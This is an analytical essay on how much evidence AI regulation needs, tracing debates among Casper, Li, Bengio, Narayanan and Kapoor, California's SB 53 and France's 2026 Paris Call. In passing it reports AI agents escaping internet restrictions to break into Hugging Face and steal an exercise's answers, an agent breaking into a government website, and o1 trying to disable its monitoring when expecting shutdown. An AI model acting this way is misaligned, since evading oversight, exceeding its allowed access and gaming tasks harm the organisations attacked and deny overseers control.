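- Industry does much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

The Challenger example is the most relevant to extinction, since nobody could learn from the failure and try again. But engineers had given specific warnings before the Challenger launch, so the example better supports listening to warnings than acting without any.

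The three researchers also compared the demand for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They presented three quotations without attribution and asked readers to guess the source of each. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third came from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The researchers also quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in its campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

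These precedents have two weaknesses. First, Casper and his co-authors chose them knowing that the dangers had turned out to be real, just as Max Tegmark chose GPT-4 as his example of science fiction that came true. Second, in both cases strong evidence already existed, but companies concealed it or cast doubt on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Li co-led, describes both cases in more detail. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. AI companies may also be hiding strong evidence of extinction risk, but nobody has shown that they are. The precedents are therefore a good reason to make companies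 disclose what they know, but a weaker reason for costly restrictions.

Casper and his co-authors also criticised the seventeen researchers for not disclosing their business interests. Five of them, including Li, who co-founded World Labs, had links to companies that regulation might affect. The researchers later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. They should have done so, though the omission doesn't make their argument wrong.

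### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguished between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They accepted that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban, but argued that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these help researchers and governments find out what is going on.

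They proposed 15 goals of this kind. For example, governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced systems, even those they never release
- have an independent body assess the risks and report on its methods and findings
- document whether they have procedures for shutting a system down
- report serious incidents promptly.

Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, because in a lawsuit an opponent could use documents such as an engineer's email to a manager about a fault. Without a legal duty to document risks, the company that records them most carefully may be the most exposed to lawsuits. One of the 15 goals addresses this by letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a company with poor records looks worse.

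As of February 2025, governments had done little of this. By the researchers' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. The United States and Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, had each adopted just one, a government institute to study AI.

The distinction also helps with one of Li's objections to SB 1047. She called its $100 million threshold arbitrary, and Casper and his co-authors agreed that a model's cost can be a poor guide to its danger. But if crossing the threshold only requires a company to register a model, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake would matter much more if it kept the company from releasing the model.

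Their defence of process rules is convincing up to a point. They answered complaints about the burden by noting that leading companies had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They answered fears that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. However, a reporting rule doesn't prevent harm by itself. If a company reported that its new model was trying to evade control, the government would still need the power to intervene.

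### Bengio's precautionary argument

Some researchers think the risk already justifies more than reporting. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against grave harm.

Bengio set out the argument in the same essay where he answered the claim that extinction is a distraction. Nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. Nobody can be sure that such an AI is decades away, since most AI researchers, including Bengio, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, and the harm could be irreversible. He concluded that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and he thought most of the arguments he had heard fell far short.

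Bengio accepted that caution could delay AI's benefits, but he thought it might be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" if the extra time allowed researchers to learn how to control AI. Some people compare his argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Bengio replied that the probabilities are not tiny, because the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He added that his argument doesn't depend on infinite losses, since AI could do terrible damage without killing everyone.

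He has since put the point more strongly, saying that even a 1 per cent chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him (80000_Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). His attitude is understandable, but governments can't use it as a rule, because almost any major choice carries some chance of disaster. Slowing AI down might, for example, delay a vaccine that could have stopped a pandemic. Under the precautionary principle, governments shouldn't use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but the principle doesn't specify how much they should give up for safety.

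### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the safety reports, don't trust figures like Bengio's 5 per cent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count similar events in the past, as insurers do to estimate a driver's risk of an accident. But AI has never wiped out a species, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that other extinctions or industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics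 well enough to calculate how often large ones occur. There is no such theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk at 3 per cent, and the median professional forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the professional forecasters gave figures close to zero.

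Track records cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good, except that one never gives any event a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would greatly overestimate the probability of rare disasters, but with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

They also object on principle, because a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and they don't accept a forecaster's hunch as an explanation. They would rather governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction.

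Their criticism of the numbers is strong. Treating 5 per cent as a measurement would be a mistake, especially since worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the survey it comes from. But their last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. One reader commented underneath it that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Policies that make sense across a range of estimates also have to make sense if the risk is high.

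A government that decides not to act is behaving as if the risk of extinction from AI were too small to justify action, even if it refuses to name a probability.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures can show what the decision depends on. Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and is certain to prevent a disaster that would cost *L*. Without action, the disaster will happen with probability *p*. A government can pay for the measure now, or wait and pay only after a warning. If the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability *q*.

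Acting now costs *c* whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is, the government pays *c* when the warning comes in time and suffers *L* when it doesn't. The average cost of waiting is therefore *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*], and acting now is cheaper when

*c* < *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

Suppose the measure costs 1 and the disaster would cost 1,000. The table shows how high *p* has to be for acting now to cost less than waiting.

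| Chance of a timely warning (*q*) | Acting now is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better monitoring strengthens the case for waiting. If the chance of a timely warning rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the danger has to be about five times as likely to justify acting now.

If we use the tournament's figures for *p*, the AI experts' median of 3 per cent would justify acting now even with a 90 per cent chance of a warning. The professional forecasters' 0.38 per cent would justify acting now if that chance were 50 per cent, but not if it were 90 per cent. Two people who agree on everything except *p* can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no method can currently settle which of them is correct.

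The example depends on several assumptions:

- The measure works perfectly, and works as well late as early.
- It costs the same whenever the government pays for it, and *c* includes any benefits of AI that it delays.
- There are no false alarms.
- The government cares only about average costs.

Changing these assumptions can favour either side. A later measure might be better designed and cheaper, which would favour waiting, or it might no longer work, which would favour acting now. The size of the loss matters even more. If the disaster would cost a million instead of 1,000, and the chance of a warning is 50 per cent, acting now has the lower expected cost even when the probability of the danger is only about two in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that someone who makes the loss large enough can justify almost any policy. The formula can show what people disagree about, but nobody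 should treat its result as advice when it relies on a guess about extinction.

The chance of a timely warning matters as much as the probability of extinction but gets less attention. For a warning to help, a sign of danger has to appear, somebody has to notice it, governments have to believe it, and they have to act before it is too late. If each of these is 90 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened, the overall chance is only about 66 per cent. Even noticing the sign can't be taken for granted. In 2026 OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agent had broken into a government website.

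People who want to wait therefore have a particularly strong reason to support the reporting rules that Casper and his co-authors proposed. Suppose *p* is 0.5 per cent. If the chance of a warning is 50 per cent, the average loss from waiting is 2.5, compared with 1 from acting now. If better monitoring raises that chance to 90 per cent, the average loss from waiting falls to about 0.5. Someone who opposes both early restrictions and better monitoring has to believe that the danger is extremely unlikely.

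### Li's California report

The California report, which Li led with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, says that governments shouldn't ignore a harm just because it hasn't happened yet. Li's slogan in Paris could easily be taken to mean the opposite.

Newsom commissioned the work in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047. According to Senator Wiener's office, Newsom wanted an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models and their risks. A draft appeared on 18 March 2025, five weeks after the summit, and the final version on 17 June. Bengio and Narayanan reviewed the draft.

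Under the heading "Evidence-Based Policymaking Beyond Observed Harms", Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence includes prediction as well as observation. They counted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence. They wrote that medicine can insist on randomised trials, but the science of AI is too immature for that. As an example, they said nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. By the same reasoning, the lack of past cases that Li cited on *Firing Line* is weak evidence that AI is safe.

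The contributors quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma in full and asked lawmakers to address risks that nobody has yet observed. They wrote that they were uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, and they did not say that extinction was likely. But if the warnings are right, they wrote, the consequences of inaction now are extremely serious. This argument is close to Bengio's, but it does not include his conclusion about who bears the burden of proof.

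The contributors also said that evidence of loss of control had grown since the March draft. One of their examples was OpenAI's o1 model, which tried to disable its monitoring 5 per cent of the time when researchers led it to expect a shutdown. They said such behaviour was harmless for now, but was "concrete empirical evidence" of tendencies that might foreshadow harm.

Several of the contributors' historical cases support early action. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of control and infected between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but by the time governments took it seriously, the weaknesses were built into the network. The contributors concluded that the time for setting good rules can run out. They may be underestimating how much strict security would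 have slowed the early internet, but the comparison with AI is fair, because in both cases early design choices are hard to reverse.

On climate change, they cited the British government's Stern Review, which estimated that inaction would cost at least 5 per cent of the world's GDP each year, and perhaps 20 per cent, while action would cost about 1 per cent. Although the loss was only 5 to 20 times the cost of action, acting was worth it because scientists were already fairly sure that the planet was warming. The case for expensive early action on AI depends on a much larger possible loss and a much less certain probability.

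The contributors also qualified Li's comparison of AI rules with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the American government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. The contributors wrote that decades of debate may have been acceptable for cars, but that society has only a fraction of that time for AI. They added that a driver can reduce the risk by wearing a belt, whereas individuals can't opt out of what AI does to society.

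The report still has much in common with Li's earlier views. It recommends no particular bill and advises policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. This test is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about pathogens, but it is less useful for loss of control, because search engines are not thought to pose that danger.

Li was one of three leaders and other people did most of the writing, so we can't attribute every sentence to her. But she put her name to a broader idea of evidence than her slogan suggests. She evidently saw no conflict between calling talk of the end of humanity hyperbole and asking lawmakers to prepare for harms that haven't happened yet.

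### The paper in Science

On 31 July 2025 Li and 19 others published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in the journal Science (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The group included all 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, along with Cuéllar, Chayes and Scott Singer, who had worked on the California report. They took the California approach to a wider scientific audience, arguing that governments have to develop evidence-based policy deliberately. They wrote that it is "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy in practice, even if it may seem obvious that it should.

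The group that Casper and his co-authors had criticised for demanding a high standard of evidence had thus joined people who counted simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. Casper and his co-authors had already discussed their work with Rishi Bommasani, lead author on both the 2024 article and the Science paper, and thanked him for it.

### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties for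 companies that break it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law is about catastrophes, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risk, even if no catastrophe has happened, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for doing so. In Casper and his co-authors' terms, it is almost entirely a process regulation.

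One of its duties goes beyond what Li recommended in Paris, where she asked governments to concentrate on applications of AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. This partly addresses the risk that a model might cause harm before any customer uses it.

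Lawmakers weakened the bill in two ways that affect the quality of the evidence. According to a California Assembly committee, an earlier version would have required annual audits by outsiders from 2030, following the report's advice on independent assessment. The final law only requires developers to say how far outside evaluators were involved. According to another Assembly analysis, late amendments also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". This is hard to reconcile with the report's advice to look beyond observed harm. A dangerous failure caught just in time may be the most useful warning a company could give, but for some kinds of incident the law doesn't require companies to report these near misses.

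Still, the report influenced the law. In a statement published by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Cuéllar said SB 53 moved California towards the report's principle of "trust but verify". Li called it "a step toward evidence-based policymaking", according to Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations*. The law also begins planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which fits Li's long campaign to give universities more computing power.

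### What the two sides now agree on

People who want a high standard of evidence and people who want precaution now agree that governments should make AI companies disclose more. Both want companies to explain how they manage serious risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test their models. They also agree that laboratory experiments and modelling of future outcomes count as evidence, although they give them different weight. In August 2026 an international group of researchers called for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, using almost the same language as the earlier California report.

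Such rules make sense on either view of the risk, so both sides can agree on them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and incident reports also reveal ordinary faults and fraud. For Bengio, the same reports make a timely warning more likely.

They still disagree about what governments should do before a warning comes. Bengio thinks the present uncertainty justifies slowing down if necessary, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't justify restricting AI development. They would probably also disagree about how alarming a report has to be before a government steps in. SB 53 requires companies to describe the risks they find but doesn't say what level of risk is too high.

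## Why did France call for AI safety in November 2026?

On 9 November 2026, Macron's office published the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its signatories named loss of control as a danger of frontier AI, a danger the French organisers had left out of the 2025 Paris summit. The French foreign minister had said it should be taken seriously because AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer. The attacks explain much of France's call, but Macron had already asked for stricter rules in June, when he was worried about who could get hold of the most powerful models.

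### Delhi, February 2026

French policy had hardly changed by February 2026, when India hosted the next summit in the series. Macron's speech of 19 February, transcribed in dig.watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), was mainly about staying independent of the United States and China. He praised Mistral, by then worth €12 billion, and said France was delivering the data centres he had announced in Paris. He corrected "misinformed friends" who thought Europe cared only about regulation. He discussed the danger to children more than any other, inviting India to join France in keeping under-15s off social networks, and did not mention loss of control over AI.

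Bouverot spoke the next day and left safety until last. According to dig.watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she said, "We must speak about safety. Especially for children," and asked for better age checks and action against cyberbullying. In 2024 she had avoided the word "safety" because she thought it held people back, but now she used it for familiar harms to children.

Later that day, at a session on science and AI governance, a UN official asked her what scientific evidence she would take to Macron to change his policy. She replied that people fear what they don't understand, and quoted Marie Curie: "nothing in life is to be feared. Everything is to be understood" (transcript in dig.watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026). Her example was a prediction she attributed to Elon Musk at Bletchley, that half of all jobs would disappear within two years. It hadn't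 come true. She said a government that believed it would have planned a basic income, whereas one that expects most jobs to change will pay for training.

She was right that a bad forecast can lead to a bad policy. But Curie is an awkward authority on fear, because she probably died from exposure to radiation, whose dangers scientists of her time understood poorly. Understanding something better can also show that people should have feared it more. Yoshua Bengio told the same session that policymakers have to pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof that it will happen.

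### Évian, June 2026

Macron first asked for rules on frontier models at the G7 summit he hosted in Évian. "We must succeed in better regulating them," he told reporters on 17 June (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). He wanted to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. He proposed that a group of democracies set common standards and share what they learned about security, and said ministers would meet in September to work on this.

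Macron was warning about hostile people misusing a model that worked as intended. He said nothing about a model that might evade its operators. The leaders also adopted nine joint statements in Évian, on subjects including Ebola, drug trafficking and protecting children online, but none was about frontier AI.

The week before, the American government had given Macron another reason to care about these models by barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had taken both offline to comply. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the models could be dangerous, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States to share its best AI with other democracies, and said France would spend more on its own industry in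 case the United States refused.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders at lunch that the world needed an international forum to set standards for testing AI. But a week earlier, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had accused American rivals of a "marketing of fear" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). French officials had held the same suspicion before the 2025 summit, and some in French industry still held it when Macron began to move away from it.

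### The Security Council, September 2026

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting about AI on the 23rd. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, summoned Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Barrot explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), an article published under his name on 30 October. He cited serious accidents that summer with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Between 9 and 13 July, he wrote, OpenAI's models got past the protections meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, to steal the answers to the exercise they were doing. He concluded that AI models can act outside the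 limits their designers set, which makes them a very real threat, and added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

His account of Anthropic's models is less reliable. He wrote that they broke into a company's systems and tried to spread malicious code using fake identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access. He seems to have merged Anthropic's own tests with a British government test in which an agent invented fake identities. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access in the British test, so the mistake makes it sound more like an escape than it was. His main point still holds, because in both cases agents attacked targets nobody had meant them to attack.

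At the Security Council meeting, the French minister Barrot compared the state of AI with the dawn of the atomic age and with HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He used science fiction to explain real events, although Bouverot had said nineteen months earlier that it was high time to move from science fiction to the real world. The comparison with HAL overstated what had happened, because HAL kills people who plan to disconnect it and none of the agents in 2026 had fought a shutdown.

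The company heads were just as blunt. Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global body to constrain AI, and the Chinese ambassador warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique".

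Other governments were moving in the same direction. The day before the meeting, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 14 October, Macron devoted a whole meeting of France's defence council to AI. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) pointed out that French companies' security obligations meanwhile depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not yet debated, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

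### What is in the Paris Call?

About 50 people took part in the November meeting, in Paris or by video, including heads of government, Altman, Amodei and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had described a much more modest gathering of European AI practitioners and researchers.

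Afterwards, Macron wrote on X that AI was advancing very fast and that, "as we have already seen", it posed "real risks to our collective security" (English translation in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). He named three priorities on which he said everyone had made commitments:

- independent, public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models
- better sharing of alerts when a serious incident happens
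- accountability for the companies that develop the models.

The declaration follows the same plan. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It is meant to focus on misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them.

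Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments and companies promise to share information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm. Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

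The Call therefore explicitly covers loss of control as well as misuse. It does not mention extinction, existential risk or children, although Macron had put children first in Delhi. Its subjects are almost the reverse of those in the Paris statement of February 2025.

| Subject | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | no | yes |
| Cyber attacks and other dangerous misuse | no | yes |
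| Testing of advanced models | no | yes |
| Extinction | no | no |
| Jobs | yes | no |
| Energy use | yes | no |
| Reliable information | yes | no |
| Countries that signed | 58 | 9 |

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch government's copy, published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

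Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it wanted the statement to cover national security more fully. Its ministers had changed by November 2026, but its decision to sign this time makes that complaint look more sincere, especially since the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta certainly knew about the discussions, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Meta's chief AI officer had both been at the lunch in Évian.

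CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Call was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also doesn't repeat the promise that companies made in Seoul to hold back a model they could not make safe enough, and it has no deadline or penalty. Its shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control. This answers Fei-Fei Li's objection to the "kill switch" in California's SB 1047, since developers don't have to be able to switch off copies that other people have downloaded. But the promise would be of little use against a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers.

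The French title is vaguer than the English one. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has both "safety", which usually refers to accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security", which usually refers to attacks. Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) has only "sécurité", which can mean either. A French reader who sees only the title could think the declaration is about cybersecurity.

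### What changed French policy?

Barrot cited the agent incidents as the reason, which fits the change in what French officials feared. In June, Macron talked about the wrong people obtaining a model, but by September, after the incidents, Barrot was talking about models that act outside their designers' limits. The Call also promises to report "AI control incidents", a direct response to Barrot's complaint that governments did not know what they were missing. It probably mattered, too, that one of the victims was partly French.

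But the incidents can't explain why Macron wanted to regulate frontier models in the first place. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, more than three weeks after his press conference in Évian.

Models with strong hacking abilities better explain what Macron said in June, since he gave cybersecurity as one of his reasons. France later had more cause to worry about hacking in general. On the day of the Call, CNN reported that France had accused Iran of an attack in October that sabotaged the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets. Nothing in Open Magazine's account of the attack suggests that AI was involved, and the attack came too late to explain what Macron said in Évian or what Barrot said at the UN. At most, it made security more pressing for the people who met on 9 November.

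The American restrictions on foreign access also fit the timing of the Call, and they fit Macron's long-standing goals, since he had presented AI as a matter of sovereignty at the 2025 summit. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off a French user's access to the best models within days, citing security. If democracies tested models together and trusted each other's results, the US would have less reason to shut out its allies. Macron more or less made this argument when he said that the answer to the danger could not be a lack of cooperation between democracies. This motive explains why he wanted common standards, but it doesn't explain why the Call covers models that evade control, which a government that only wanted access would have little reason to bring up.

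Warnings from the heads of the laboratories probably mattered least on their own. Amodei had called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in February 2025, and France had carried on as before. Altman's change was more striking because he had been asking governments to let companies innovate before that summit. His warning at the UN made it harder to claim that only campaigners and a few professors were worried. Still, Mensch's reaction in June shows that a French executive could see such warnings as an American attempt to protect their market.

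Mistral signed the Call five months later. Mensch may have changed his mind after the incidents, or may have decided that the Call would do Mistral little harm. The signatories promise to preserve the benefits of open models, on which much of Mistral's business depends, though they acknowledge the danger that users will remove the models' safeguards.

So French policy seems to have changed in two steps. By June, powerful models and American restrictions had made frontier AI a security issue, and the summer's incidents then added a concern about loss of control.

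### Did France abandon the framing or apply it?

France arguably gave up the view it had taken in 2025. The organisers of its summit had treated the fears behind Bletchley as science fiction, and Bouverot had doubted that "frontier models" or "red teaming" would mean anything to ordinary citizens, yet the Call uses both terms. She and Li had also wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI, whereas the Call applies to the model itself, from training onwards. The signatories also want to hear about warning signs before serious harm occurs.

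One can also argue that France kept to its principle while the facts changed. In February 2025, Bouverot had said that there was no evidence of AI escaping control "today". By September 2026, Barrot could give dates, company names and a victim. Macron's phrase "as we have already seen" likewise refers to experience rather than a forecast. The Call still does not mention extinction, for which the incidents provided almost no evidence. The French AI commission had already asked for vigilance and testing in 2024, and the Call's first promise is close to Bouverot's earlier wish for common standards.

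French officials' statements in 2026 fit the second account better. The officials never said they had been wrong, and at each stage they were responding to a recent event. But this account is too favorable to them in one respect. If they had said in 2025 only that the evidence was thin, the incidents would simply have been a reason to update their policy. Instead they called the fears raised at Bletchley science fiction, which put loss of control among the things that sensible governments need not prepare for, and eighteen months later they were preparing for it in a hurry. They also did not change policy in response to the laboratory experiments published before the 2025 summit, but only after agents had broken into real systems.

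The two accounts imply different policies on dangers that have not yet caused an incident. A government that had abandoned the framing would discuss extinction, or at least fund research on how it might happen, while one that still applied it would wait for another accident. The Call is somewhere in between, because its signatories promise to prepare for "growing autonomy" in general, not only for a repeat of what happened in July.

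### What stayed the same

Macron was as keen on AI as ever. The Call begins by praising AI as a source of economic, scientific and social progress, and presents safety as the foundation for adopting it. On 3 December 2026 he called for more public and private investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He also warned companies not to replace junior employees with language models. He evidently saw no conflict between building AI faster and controlling it better, though a race with the United States and China will make it harder for any company to stop and shut a model down.

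Present harms also stayed on the French agenda, but outside the Call. The day after the meeting, Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reported that France was drawing up a charter to protect its citizens from AI. In Delhi, Bouverot had announced a competition to find more energy-efficient AI. Current AI, the foundation launched at the Paris summit, was working on an open device for translating Indian languages.

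Neither Bouverot nor Li seems to have withdrawn what they said in 2025. In Delhi, Bouverot still said that understanding would overcome fear, and she still cited failed predictions from Bletchley. But she spoke five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so her remarks are weak evidence of what she thinks now. Li had already accepted a broader idea of evidence in her California report, but did not retract her slogan.
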